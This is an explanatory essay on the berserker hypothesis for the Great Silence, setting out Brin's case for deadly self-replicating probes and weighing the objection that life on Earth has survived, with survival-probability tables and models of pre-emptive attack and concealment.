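# The berserker hypothesis for the Great Silence and the objection that Earth survives

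## What the hypothesis says and the case for it

The berserker hypothesis is one of many proposed explanations for why nobody has found a trace of extraterrestrial civilizations. It holds that such civilizations arise and that self-replicating probes destroy them. A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that flies to a star, mines its asteroids or planets, and builds copies of itself to send on to other stars. A berserker is a probe that does this and also kills life or civilizations, by design or through a malfunction. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin, who argued for the idea in a scientific journal in 1983, used the term "deadly probe".

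Astronomers have found no confirmed signal from another civilization, no sign of a visit and no visible engineering work, and Brin named this the Great Silence. It is puzzling because of arguments that civilizations or their machines should have spread through the Galaxy by now. Without those arguments it might not be much of a puzzle, since the stars are far apart and people have listened for only a few decades. The conflict between the arguments and the silence is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reputedly asked where they all were. Brin (1983), in *The Great Silence*, wrote that if ships can cross interstellar space at speeds well below that of light, then spacefaring species "or their machine surrogates, should pervade the Galaxy."

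### The Hart–Tipler argument

The astrophysicist Michael Hart gave the paradox its most influential form in a 1975 paper, which Zuckerman and Hart (1995) reprinted in *Extraterrestrials*. Hart began with the observation, which he labeled Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He reasoned that if the Galaxy had other civilizations, some would have developed space travel and colonized it, much as people colonized the Earth. Since none are here, he concluded that no other civilizations exist in the Galaxy.

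Hart spends most of the paper trying to rule out ways that aliens could exist and yet be absent from Earth. Interstellar travel might be infeasible, or they might have chosen not to come, not had time to arrive, or come and left. Hart calculated that a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would reach Sirius in 88 years, which is not too long for a crew of robots or for a ship that carries several generations of people. If the ship runs on hydrogen fusion and turns a third of the energy into motion, it must set out with about nine times its own mass in fuel to both speed up and brake. Hart also estimated that a wave of such ships could cross the Galaxy in 650,000 years without stopovers, or two million with pauses to establish colonies, according to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*.

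In 1980, the cosmologist Frank Tipler extended the argument by replacing the colonists with machines. He used the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing automata and asked what would follow if a civilization put such a device aboard a probe. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), the change mainly reduced the cost. The makers pay for a few probes, enough to be sure that one of them copies itself in another system, and further copying spreads the probes through the rest of the Galaxy at no extra cost to the makers.

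If a single probe builds two copies and then stops, and each copy does the same, the thirty-eighth round of copying yields about 275 billion probes, roughly the number of stars in the Galaxy. The spread would be slower than this doubling suggests, because probes in the interior would soon find every neighboring star occupied. Only those at the outer edge could reach unoccupied stars, so the time needed to fill the Galaxy depends on how fast that edge advances.

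Estimates of that timetable vary greatly, mostly because people assume different speeds and different pauses. Brin's *Xenology*, which he wrote for the magazine *Analog* as a popular version of the 1983 paper, describes a model by Eric Jones of Los Alamos in which settlers fill the Galaxy in 60 million years. Their ships travel at up to a tenth of the speed of light, but they spend most of their time filling up one system before they leave for the next. To cover the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years in that time, the frontier need average only about a six-hundredth of light speed. Jones took his growth and emigration rates from the settlement of Polynesia.

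Because probes don't need to raise populations, a line of them moving at a tenth of light speed would cross the same distance in a million years, or in ten million if they stopped for nine years out of every ten to mine and build. Most published figures are in roughly that range. Brin, in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, gives three million years for a probe at every star, without stating a speed. Universe Today's *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life* gives 300,000 to 20 million years. Tipler allowed 300 million, but he assumed rockets no better than those of his day. Centauri Dreams reports a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that even a wave moving at the speed of the Voyager spacecraft would spread across the galaxy in two billion years, less than half the Earth's age of 4.5 billion years.

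The argument also extends to civilizations outside the Milky Way. Webb, in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens*, describes work by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg at Oxford on probes that travel between galaxies. If civilizations had launched such probes a billion years ago at 80 percent of light speed, the probes could have arrived here from more than a million galaxies by now.

According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, Tipler concluded that humanity is alone, and Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that nobody would build such probes. They thought the probes were too much like a virus, dangerous both to their makers and to any species in their path. The berserker hypothesis is that somebody built them despite this danger.

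### Saberhagen and Benford

The hypothesis takes its name from the berserkers that Fred Saberhagen introduced in "Fortress Ship", a short story of January 1963, and continued to write about for four decades. They are intelligent machines, some enormous warships, left over from a war between two alien species. One side built them to exterminate the other. They did so, then exterminated their builders too, and have been crossing the Galaxy ever since, killing whatever is alive. SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* traces the idea of a leftover doomsday machine to a Theodore Sturgeon story of 1948. Webb suspects that Saberhagen also had in mind the "Doomsday weapon" of Cold War strategists, a device that would kill everyone, including its owners.

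Gregory Benford, another novelist, supplied a variant that matters more for the scientific argument. As Brin describes it, a fearful species fills the Galaxy with self-replicating probes to prevent competition from arising anywhere. The probes wait, and when one detects new radio traffic, it homes in on the source with powerful bombs. Brin added that broadcasts of *I Love Lucy* had already left Earth and could not be recalled.

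### Brin's case

By 1983 the debate had two camps, and Brin thought both suffered from wishful thinking. In his paper he tried to compare every explanation and identify the assumptions each required. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, still called Brin's paper the last major review of the subject.

Brin sorted explanations of the silence using the Drake equation, which estimates the number of technological civilizations in the Galaxy. It multiplies the rate at which suitable stars form by how many have planets, how many planets suit life, how often life, intelligence and technology then appear, and the average lifetime of a civilization. Most explanations assume that one of these numbers is tiny. People who believe humanity is alone tend to choose an early factor, such as the chance that intelligence evolves. Those who expect to hear from aliens soon keep the early factors large and choose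 a later one, often the lifetime, because they think young civilizations blow themselves up.

He also held every explanation to a principle he called non-exclusiveness. Diversity is normal unless some mechanism enforces conformity, so an explanation should not require every civilization to behave alike. Brin later pointed out that if 99 percent of civilizations lost themselves in virtual reality and never left home, the remaining one percent would still fill the Galaxy. The "zoo" idea, in which aliens leave the Earth alone as a kind of wildlife preserve, has a similar problem. Stars drift relative to one another as the Galaxy turns, so a planet that has conservationists for neighbors in one epoch may have less scrupulous ones ten million years later.

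Deadly probes pass this test better than almost any other explanation on the list. The explanation works even if nearly all civilizations are peaceful, curious or indifferent to space travel, because one launch is enough. The probes copy themselves and outlast their makers, so from then on the Galaxy normally has probes in it. *The 'Great Silence'*, an unsigned lecture summary of Brin's paper, illustrates the point by supposing that one species in ten thousand is paranoid or xenophobic. The explanation doesn't require life to be rare, intelligence to be a fluke or starflight to be too expensive.

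If probes kill every civilization soon after it discovers radio, then one factor in the Drake equation, the average lifetime of a civilization, is small. In the popular version, Brin lists deadly probes among the things that might shorten it. But the hypothesis does not assume that civilizations are fragile or suicidal, and they might have lasted for ages if left alone.

Brin concluded that only two of the proposals he had surveyed appeared "wholly consistent with observation and with non-exclusivity". Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984) reprinted the passage, in which he named them "Deadly Probes" and "Ecological Holocaust" and called both depressing to consider. In an ecological holocaust, waves of settlers use up the planets they occupy, wipe out the higher animals there and then die off. Intelligence then needs tens of millions of years to evolve again in that region of space.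 Humanity would be the first intelligent species to evolve in its neighborhood after such a collapse.

This is a strong but limited result. Deadly probes contradict nothing Brin took to be known and require fewer assumptions about alien psychology than their rivals do, but that is not evidence that the probes exist. A hypothesis in which the civilizations we might have detected have been destroyed will fit a silent sky more or less automatically. Brin is less enthusiastic in his popular article, where he remarks that every idea on the list, including deadly probes, has its problems.

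### Hiding instead of dying

Readers often confuse the berserker hypothesis with the dark forest hypothesis, which is named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin. Under the dark forest hypothesis, the Galaxy may hold many living civilizations that keep quiet because they fear what might hear them. In Brin's scenario, the sky is silent because the civilizations that would have produced detectable signals are dead.

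In a paper he wrote in 2005 and released some years later, the physicist Adrian Kent defended a version of the hiding idea in which evolution favors species that stay inconspicuous on a cosmic scale. The economist Robin Hanson objected in Overcoming Bias' *On Berserkers* that Kent had not shown any particular scenario of this kind to be coherent. In a comment in The Kurzweil Library's *A Darwinian explanation for the Fermi paradox*, Brin said the idea was old but "could be true".

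As Hanson's title suggests, usage is loose. He had already applied the word "Berserker" to a Galaxy full of life playing dead in a 1996 mailing-list message, which Bishop (1996) answered under the heading *re: low profile*. Webb also allows for a few survivors who keep silent for fear of attracting berserkers. The berserker and dark forest ideas are compatible. Universal hiding clearly seems to violate non-exclusiveness, since some civilization ought to be careless or brave enough to speak up, but berserkers could explain the silence by removing those that do. Unlike the dark forest, however, Brin's argument doesn't require a population of listeners in hiding.

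### Two origins and two triggers

Hostile civilizations might build berserkers. Webb finds this hard to believe, because berserkers would also threaten their builders, and because a species that wanted the Galaxy for itself could settle it first. Benford's fearful species instead wants to stop rivals from ever appearing. Whether this policy is sane hardly matters to the argument, because only a few civilizations would have to adopt it.

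Berserkers might also come from copying errors. Webb imagines a cosmic ray striking the memory of a harmless explorer and changing its instruction from finding new life to finding and killing it. Filling the Galaxy takes hundreds of billions of copies, so a fault that occurred in one copy in a billion would still occur hundreds of times. Most faults would presumably disable a probe rather than make it kill, and Webb's "gut feeling" is that anyone able to build these machines would also know how to safeguard them. Saberhagen's berserkers are an intermediate case, because their builders meant them to kill, but not to kill everybody.

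Versions of the hypothesis also differ in what triggers an attack, and this difference determines how well they stand up to evidence. A life-triggered probe attacks any living planet it finds. It could recognize one from a great distance by a biosignature, a sign of life such as oxygen together with methane in the atmosphere. Saberhagen's machines are of this type. A technology-triggered probe ignores microbes, forests and dinosaurs and attacks only when it detects something like radio. Benford's probes work this way. So do those in Brin's 1983 paper, where the victims die shortly after they discover radio, although Brin did not use the label.

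The version with the famous name is not the one with the best argument. If probes attack all life, living planets should be scarce, and Earth's survival needs explaining. If they attack only once technology appears, the Galaxy could be full of living worlds on which nobody has yet built a transmitter. Webb complains that this added trigger spoils an elegant solution, and it does require another assumption.

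In a later essay on messages to aliens, written after a 2011 debate on the subject, Brin puts the likelihood of the "classic destroy-all-life berserker probe" near zero, because the Earth's atmosphere has shown detectable signs of life for more than a billion years. He says that physics allows hostile machines, such as a probe already in the solar system that steers asteroids toward the Earth, but he considers such scenarios unlikely. By 2014, when he wrote *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* for Cato Unbound, he had catalogued more than a hundred explanations of the silence. From his "top ten" he picked out feudalism, in which ruling castes on most worlds hold back science and never permit spaceflight. He said that others ranked just as high, and did not mention berserkers.

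## The objection that life on Earth should already have been destroyed

Brin's reason for giving up on the classic berserker is also the standard objection to the hypothesis. Earth has had life for billions of years, and nothing has wiped it out. Webb writes that the berserker scenario "suffers from a Fermi paradox of its own", because machines that silenced every other civilization should have sterilized this planet too. The argument has four premises:

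1. Probes thorough enough to silence the Galaxy would have reached, or at least watched, every planetary system in it.
2. Life on Earth has been detectable for a very long time.
3. Probes that detected it would have destroyed it.
4. Life on Earth is still here.

These claims can't all be true, and nobody disputes the fourth, so anyone defending the berserker hypothesis has to give up one of the first three. The first is hard to give up because it comes from the Fermi paradox itself. If machines can spread through the Galaxy fast enough to make the absence of aliens puzzling, berserkers can spread just as fast.

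Other authors have made versions of this argument in other contexts. Cortellesi (2020), in *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, defends sending messages to aliens partly on the ground that hostile civilizations have already had ample time to find Earth's biosignatures and act on them. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) uses the same point about time to suggest that aliens may already be here and watching. Critics of the dark forest hypothesis make a similar argument about living civilizations. Karim Jebari, a researcher in Stockholm, told Andrews in *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?* that if there are many civilizations and some could destroy humanity, "we have to explain how that has not happened".

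In the same article, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford describes a civilization that destroys any planet it finds with "life or technology", and says this would explain the Fermi paradox. The two triggers have very different implications for Earth, which has had life for billions of years but radio for little more than a century. Ćirković seems to favor technology as the trigger. A CERN Courier review of a later book of his describes him as "particularly fond" of deadly probes that attack once they notice humanity's noise, so his view does not support the objection.

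### How long Earth has looked alive

Oxygen and methane react and remove each other from the air, so an atmosphere with plenty of both must have something resupplying them. More generally, according to an abstract quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Ambiguity of Exoplanet Biosignatures* (2024), living things push an atmosphere out of chemical balance, and the imbalance counts as evidence of life if it is much larger than lifeless processes could produce.

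Microbes lived on Earth by about 3.5 billion years ago, and perhaps earlier. For about the next billion years, the air held almost no oxygen. It probably held far more methane than it does today, but reactions between water and rock also make methane, so a distant astronomer might have been unsure whether it came from life. Oxygen from photosynthetic bacteria began to build up in the air about 2.4 to 2.3 billion years ago.

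Atmospheric oxygen seems to have stayed low from roughly 1.8 billion to 800 million years ago, with estimates ranging from about a tenth of the present level to a thousandth or less. Near the bottom of that range, the mark oxygen leaves in visible light would be too faint for any telescope astronomers now plan, and methane was probably scarce as well. Ozone might still have revealed the oxygen, because it forms from oxygen and absorbs ultraviolet light strongly even in small amounts. So the usual claim that Earth has had an obvious biosignature for over two billion years holds for an observer with a good ultraviolet telescope, but others might have noticed nothing until the last 800 million years.

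Oxygen can also be a false sign of life. Centauri Dreams describes a model in which lifeless rocky planets accumulate it, depending on the water and other volatile materials they start with. A false alarm is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to announce a discovery, but it matters less to a machine that kills whatever might be alive, because the machine only makes a wasted trip.

None of this matters much for a probe inside the solar system, which could photograph microbial mats along the shore or sample the sea. The first premise implies that such a probe was present, or at least visited regularly. The objection therefore doesn't depend on the oxygen signal, and without it the period of danger goes back 3.5 billion years.

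### Thirty-eight visits

If a wave of probes takes 60 million years to cross the Galaxy, the slow figure from Jones's model of settlement, and one wave follows another, there would be about 38 waves in 2.3 billion years. If Earth has an independent 90 percent chance of surviving each wave, its chance of surviving them all is 0.9^38, or about 2 percent.

Thirty-eight is a small number of visits by the standards of this literature. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) divides the age of the Earth by a crossing time of a million years and gets up to 4,500 opportunities to visit. The result depends heavily on the inputs:

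| Period in which probes could recognize life on Earth | Crossing time | Visits | Chance of survival if each visit spares Earth 90% of the time | Chance if each spares it 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million years | 60 million years | 13 | 25% | 88% |
| 2.3 billion years | 60 million years | 38 | 2% | 68% |
| 3.5 billion years | 60 million years | 58 | 0.2% | 56% |
| 2.3 billion years | 10 million years | 230 | 3 in 100 billion | 10% |

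Earth could therefore have survived visits by incompetent probes. To have an even chance of surviving 38 visits, it would need about a 98 percent chance of surviving each one.

The low chance of survival depends mostly on the assumption that the visits are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the odds on the next. If the probes spared Earth for a lasting reason, such as a program that ignores microbes, the same reason would apply on every later visit. In the extreme case, the first visit determines the outcome of all 38, and the chance of survival is 90 percent instead of 2.

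The calculation therefore counts only against probes that are built to destroy life on Earth but repeatedly fail. Suppose someone is initially only 10 percent confident that the probes have a rule against attacking microbes, and otherwise expects the 38 independent rolls. The rule guarantees survival, while the rolls give it about a 2 percent chance. After learning that Earth survived, they should be about 86 percent confident in the rule, assuming the probes exist.

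### Only survivors can ask

A quick reply to the 2 percent figure is that only survivors could calculate it. If probes destroyed nearly every living planet, people on the planets that escaped would all see an unbroken history of survival, and could all wrongly conclude that nothing had been trying to kill them. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Ćirković allows for something similar when he writes that malfunctioning probes might leave pockets of old habitable worlds.

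The retort is right about Earth, but the hypothesis also has to explain why we see no other civilizations. In his popular article, Brin supposes, for illustration, that a million technological species arise in the Galaxy. If each of their planets had the same 2 percent chance of surviving, around 18,000 species would survive. Any one of them could fill the Galaxy, so probes that missed this many would not explain the silence.

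The hypothesis is consistent if the probes are deadlier. To reduce a million civilizations to about one, each visit would need to have about a 30 percent chance of being fatal. Humanity could then be the only survivor, and the selection effect would explain why humans find themselves on such a lucky planet. If there are enough galaxies, the probes could be deadlier still and a few lone survivors would remain somewhere.

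But the selection effect also predicts that planets where intelligence evolved quickly will be heavily overrepresented among the survivors, because every visit destroys some of the planets that remain. Earth fits this prediction badly. At 30 percent a visit, a planet that produced intelligence a billion years sooner would have been about 400 times likelier to survive. The explanation therefore has to assume that such early starts are extremely rare, which they may be, since nobody knows how fast intelligence usually evolves. The selection effect can reconcile life-triggered probes with Earth's survival, but only if the probes leave almost nobody alive and intelligence almost never evolves that early.

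### Wrong time, wrong place, or already dead

Perhaps somebody launched the probes only recently. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) notes that alien probes might be on their way now and still be several million years from arriving, which would explain Earth's survival. But a recent launch would not explain the long silence before it. Ćirković cites work by the astronomer Charles Lineweaver that puts the median age of Earth-like planets at 6.4 billion years, 1.9 billion more than Earth's. Civilizations on many of them would have had a huge head start and no berserkers to stop them. If life is rare or starflight is impossible, that would explain why none spread, but it would also explain today's silence without berserkers.

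One possible answer is that the Galaxy was hostile to intelligent life until recently. Ćirković discusses a proposal by James Annis that gamma-ray bursts, enormous explosions that can irradiate much of a galaxy, repeatedly set back the evolution of intelligence. The first civilization and its probes might then be recent. However, the bursts would then account for billions of years of silence, and berserkers only for the short period since.

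Earth might instead lie in a region that berserkers have not reached. Ćirković mentions models of settlement, by Geoffrey Landis and others, in which expansion stalls in some directions and leaves large empty bubbles surrounded by colonies. If berserkers spread this way, the worlds outside Earth's bubble would be dead, which could explain their silence. But the Sun takes about 230 million years to orbit the Galaxy and has done so about ten times since oxygen began to build up on Earth, and its neighboring stars have changed over that time. The bubble would have to last through all those orbits, or Earth would have to keep moving into new bubbles. Any other living planets in the bubble would be safe too, so it would still be necessary to explain why none of them produced a civilization.

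Or the probes may have died out. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), Kowald proposed that copying errors build up over generations until the machines stop working. Each civilization would then be surrounded by a small sphere of probes that others rarely encounter. This would explain why no probes have come here, but it would also prevent berserkers from silencing civilizations beyond their own neighborhood. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) disputes the premise. It argues that probes can protect their instructions well enough to keep errors from accumulating out of control, and that they keep expanding as long as they copy themselves faster than they fail.

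The probes might also prey on each other, since a badly copied probe could stop recognizing its relatives and start mining them for parts. The 2019 predator–prey study modeled this and concluded that large numbers of the prey survive throughout the Galaxy, calling the idea "in effect not a solution at all". Fourmilab's *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2021) reproduces that conclusion. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022), named after the standard equations for predators and prey, reached the same conclusion. These models cover probes that prey on other probes rather than berserkers that attack planets, but they suggest that cannibalism would not reliably clear a galaxy of machines.

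The berserkers might have died out anyway. If that happened before Earth had a visible biosignature, civilizations have had more than two billion years to arise and spread without opposition, and the silence is still unexplained. If it happened recently on an astronomical timescale, berserkers were active for most of Earth's history, and its survival is as puzzling as before. A date in between leaves some of both problems.

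### Were the mass extinctions failed attacks?

Nearly all the large animals on land died out 66 million years ago, at the end of the Cretaceous period, along with many microscopic organisms in the sea. Brin speculated in his popular article that aliens might have contributed, and people sometimes take this as support for berserkers. But the aliens he described were settlers who colonized the Earth about 70 million years ago and began to drive its animals to extinction. Later, settlers living in space fought those on the ground and bombarded them with redirected asteroids, incidentally killing the remaining dinosaurs. He thought the asteroids might still hold ruins, which would be the real test of the idea. Brin called the explanation "admittedly tenuous" and placed it near the bottom of his catalog. If anything, it illustrates his other favored explanation, the ecological holocaust.

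He counted the arrival of flowering plants "about this time" as one possible sign of interference, but fossils show them spreading more than 130 million years ago, long before the colonists land in his scenario.

The evidence for an impact is excellent. In *Mass extinctions caused by large bolide impacts* (1987), Alvarez wrote that a mountain-sized piece of solar system debris had caused the extinction, and pointed to an unusual layer of clay laid down at that moment. The clay is rich in iridium, a metal scarce in the Earth's crust but much more common in meteorites. Geologists have since identified a crater of the right age, about 180 kilometers across, at Chicxulub in Mexico.

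Brin was right that a natural impact and an aimed one would leave the same traces. However, astronomers expect a rock that size to hit the Earth naturally every hundred million years or so. Most geologists trace the worst extinction, 252 million years ago, to volcanic eruptions in Siberia. These events would also have been weak attacks, since microbes survived every one and the air kept its oxygen. A machine that can reach the asteroid belt has many rocks to throw, so it would be odd for it to throw one, detect that the planet was still alive, and then do nothing for 66 million years.

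### Why would a machine wait?

These replies all assume that the probes would kill any microbes they found. The remaining reply is that the third premise is false and the probes would spare microbes, because they attack only technology.

Waiting to attack until a civilization has radio seems at first like bad strategy, because it may have starships a few centuries later, whereas microbes can't fight or flee. Distance makes waiting riskier. Cortellesi points out that if aliens a thousand light-years away picked up a message from Earth, they couldn't know whether humanity had since died out or was settling the nearest twenty systems. Probes already nearby would avoid that delay, but their builders would have to keep one working at every planet with life for billions of years.

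A sentry that destroyed one civilization would also have to keep watching the planet, because the surviving animals could evolve into another. Sterilizing the planet would prevent this permanently. Brin observed that small mammals gave rise to humans within about 65 million years of the dinosaurs' disappearance, and that "mice" could probably do it again.

Whether waiting makes sense depends on what the builders wanted. If they aimed to destroy civilizations before those civilizations could launch self-replicating probes of their own, a planet with only microbes would not be a target. Hanson argued in Overcoming Bias that inhabited planets would interest outsiders mainly as potential competitors for resources elsewhere, and microbes don't compete for anything beyond their own world. Novelists have imagined such machines. Hanson's later post *Berserker Breakout* quotes Brin's story "Lungfish",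 in which one kind of probe "does not waste its time destroying biospheres" and hunts only technological civilizations. The builders might also have spared living planets because they liked them or wanted to use them later.

The effort required also gives probes some reason to target civilizations rather than all life. Microbes live deep in the Earth's crust as well as in its seas, and boiling away the oceans would take thousands of times the energy of the Chicxulub impact. Destroying a civilization would take far less. Living planets may also be very numerous. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (2022) notes that if biological life is common, Earth's biosignature would not stand out. In that case, most of the planets sterilized by a probe that targets any life might never have developed radio technology. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* assumes instead that life is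 rare, and so treats Earth as a prime target. The argument from effort is weaker than it looks, though, because self-replicating probes supply their own labor.

Hanson gives another reason for restraint, which applies if several hostile species share the Galaxy. Killing a newcomer benefits all of them, but only the killer spends the effort and risks giving away its position, so each would rather leave the job to someone else. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, likewise argue that finding one civilization nearby would suggest many more that nobody has seen, which changes the calculation for anyone considering a first strike. But this may explain too much, because if every hunter leaves the killing to the others, a civilization with radio is about as safe as a planet with only simple life. Hanson also doubts that such a standoff could last a billion years, since the most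 numerous species in a region could try to break out by multiplying faster than its neighbors could contain it. Waiting is easier to explain if all the probes belong to one network and follow the same instructions.

Instructions to attack only technological life probably have to be deliberate. Someone who fears rivals has a reason to make technology the trigger, but damage from a stray cosmic ray would produce that rule only by chance. Webb's damaged explorer, for example, kills any life it finds. Accidental berserkers are therefore more likely to be indiscriminate, and Earth's history is evidence against berserkers of that kind. An explorer built to look only for radio signals might still attack more selectively if it malfunctioned.

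The objection comes close to ruling out Saberhagen's machines, or any long-established network that attacks living planets on sight. A defender can reply that such probes kill almost everyone and that humanity is a rare exception, but this requires an assumption about how slowly intelligence evolves. A defender can also reply that the probes set out only recently, but then nearly all of the silence needs another explanation. The objection does not rule out probes triggered by technology, because the relevant record for them is only as long as the history of radio, not the billions of years that Earth has had life. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* notes that the evidence of human technology has not yet traveled more than a hundred light-years, in a Galaxy 100,000 light-years across.

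## Could probes that wait for technology keep the Galaxy silent?

Life's survival on Earth for billions of years isn't evidence against probes that wait for technology, but Earth's survival through a century or so of radio might be. A signal from Earth takes D years to reach a probe D light-years away. If the probe sets out at once at a fraction v of the speed of light, it takes another D/v years to reach Earth. It therefore arrives D + D/v years after the signal left, or later if it doesn't set out immediately.

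In 1886, 140 years before 2026, Heinrich Hertz began the experiments that produced the first deliberate radio waves. A probe that detected them and responded promptly would have arrived by now if it started within 140/(1 + 1/v) light-years, where v is its speed as a fraction of light speed. That distance is about 13 light-years for a probe moving at a tenth of light speed, and 70 for one moving at nearly light speed. Earth is intact, so apparently no such probe was waiting that close.

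Hertz's spark signals barely crossed a lecture hall, though, so it is unlikely that anything near another star detected them. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* uses the same formula but counts from the 1930s, when the first shortwave broadcasts that could escape into space were made. It gives a distance of about 16 light-years for a probe travelling at a fifth of light speed. Counting from the strong broadcasts of about 1950 reduces the distances to 7 light-years at a tenth of light speed and 38 at nearly light speed. Few stars other than Alpha Centauri and Barnard's Star are within 7 light-years.

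Even these figures assume a good receiver. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away the best current or near-future human equipment could detect Earth's present transmissions. With an hour's observation, the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, could detect the combined leakage of Earth's mobile-phone networks from 4 light-years, just short of the nearest star. It could detect NASA's transmissions to its spacecraft from 65 light-years and the radar that astronomers bounce off asteroids from 12,000 light-years. But both travel in narrow beams that miss most stars, and neither has been transmitted for long enough to reach those distances. Range grows with the square root of sensitivity, so a probe would need a receiver about ten times more sensitive to detect the phone networks from 13 light-years, and about 300 times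 more sensitive from 70. Machines that can cross the Galaxy could presumably build one, but a probe with a modest antenna might still fail to detect humanity.

Earth's broadcasts would reach a probe in the asteroid belt within an hour, and the probe could be here in a few years. If the berserkers have a probe in every planetary system, as the biosphere objection assumed, and attack promptly when they hear radio, they should have attacked Earth decades ago. A defender of the hypothesis can suppose instead that the probes are far apart, respond slowly, or wait for something more threatening than radio.

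Probes spaced far apart would arrive too late. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* gives a formula to estimate how long a civilization must transmit before it can expect a visit from someone who heard it. If the visitors start from 10,000 home worlds spread evenly over the Galaxy and travel at a tenth of light speed, the result is about 11,000 years. By then the transmitting civilization could have its own probes around thousands of stars.

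### Killing everyone in time

Waiting probes can explain the silence only if four conditions hold. The probes must stop nearly every civilization before it spreads. They must stay out of sight. There must be some reason they have left Earth alone until now. And they must keep this up for billions of years without rivals or faulty copies disrupting them.

*Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013), a poster for the Royal Astronomical Society's National Astronomy Meeting, treated deadly probes as a problem in game theory. To stop every civilization, the probes would also have to destroy each one before it launched probes of its own, and a simple model shows how hard this pre-emption would be. In the model, the time between becoming detectable and launching varies from one civilization to the next. For illustration, it has a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time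 follows a bell curve, with a median of 200 years and a spread, sigma, of 0.25. About two-thirds of civilizations then launch between 156 and 257 years after they become detectable.

Suppose the probes always attack T years after a civilization becomes detectable, and let F(T) be the fraction of civilizations that would launch before then. Each civilization has a probability of 1 − F(T) of being too slow. If there are N of them and their timings are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is

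P(escape) = 1 − (1 − F(T))^N

If probes attack at 100 years, half the median time to launch, about 0.3 percent of civilizations will already have launched. Among 1,000 civilizations, the probability that at least one escapes is therefore about 0.94. If the probes attack at 50 years, only about 15 civilizations in a billion will have launched, so even among a million civilizations the probability of an escape is about 0.015.

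The margin depends heavily on sigma. The last column below keeps the same median and doubles the spread:

| Years from detectability to attack | Chance that one of 1,000 escapes (sigma 0.25) | Chance that one of a million escapes (sigma 0.25) | Chance that one of 1,000 escapes (sigma 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 75 | 4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 1 in 70,000 | 1.5% | 94% |

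With the wider spread, the probes would have to attack within about 12 years to hold a million civilizations to the same 1.5 percent. Both the spread and the median are guesses, since no known civilization has made such a launch. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, the engineer Alex Ellery describes self-replicating machines as a near-term capability for humanity, emerging within a century of radio. If the median were 100 years instead of 200, every deadline in the table would halve.

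Earth has already outlived the strictest of these deadlines, since an attack 50 years after 1950 was due in 2000. An attack at 100 years would not be due until 2050, but a network that waits that long lets about three civilizations in every thousand escape. There may have been only a few dozen civilizations, in which case a 100-year wait would probably still have caught them all. But the fewer civilizations there were, the less the Galaxy's silence needs berserkers to explain it.

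A probe already on the spot could watch each civilization and attack when a launch looked near, rather than on a fixed schedule. Lane (2025) defends something like this in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, arguing that an advanced civilization would want to remove threats and gather information, so it would study inhabited planets in secret and end potential rivals "before they become imminently dangerous." That would explain why Earth has been left alone so far, since the watchers would gain information by waiting. Lane's larger aim is to show that aliens might be active on Earth today, and the evidence offered for that includes witness reports of unidentified objects, which are weak support for probes programmed to destroy civilizations.

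Probes that watched for technology would have a looser deadline, but they would still have to be extraordinarily reliable. If they missed one launch in a million, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of a million civilizations got away. That figure may be too high, because the formula counts every missed launch as an escape, and a network with probes in every system might still catch the craft when they arrived.

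The number of civilizations may also be much larger than one galaxy can supply, because probes could arrive from other galaxies. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculated how far self-propagating technology would have spread between galaxies in an expanding universe. If it travels at a tenth of light speed and launches became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, roughly one launch per million galaxies would be enough to fill half the universe by now. If each of a million galaxies had produced 1,000 civilizations, with a median of 200 years and a sigma of 0.25, an attack at 50 years would let about 15 escape, well above Kipping's threshold. Berserkers that guarded only the Milky Way would not keep it quiet for long, so they would need to guard other galaxies too or repel whatever came from them.

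### Staying hidden

A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed must start within 4.5 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star, to arrive within 50 years. In practice, that means keeping probes in every system.

A few machines could easily be in the solar system without anybody knowing, and even thousands might escape notice if they were small and cold. Centauri Dreams points out that much of the solar system remains to be searched. Researchers have only begun to search photographs of the Moon with AI, which has already picked out debris from human missions. NASA's Dawn spacecraft visited Vesta and Ceres, the two largest objects in the asteroid belt, and Kowald took its failure to find a probe as a sign that there isn't one. But the belt has more than a million other objects over a kilometer wide. Ellery argues that mining by a self-replicating probe would be hard to tell from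 natural wear on an asteroid, and suggests looking on the Moon for the chemical residue of a nuclear reactor.

The main difficulty is keeping the number of probes that low. If two networks in the Galaxy were programmed to eliminate each other, and numbers decided the fights, a network that limited itself to a handful of probes per system would be wiped out. Both would therefore keep building until they ran short of raw material. By then they would have consumed asteroids, and perhaps moons, on a scale that astronomers could see. If this reasoning holds, deadly probes are an unlikely explanation for the Great Silence, because nobody has seen such damage.

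The conclusion depends on rivals existing, on their being unable to agree on a truce, and on large numbers being conspicuous. A network that started first and killed every later civilization would have no rivals except those that arose among its own copies.

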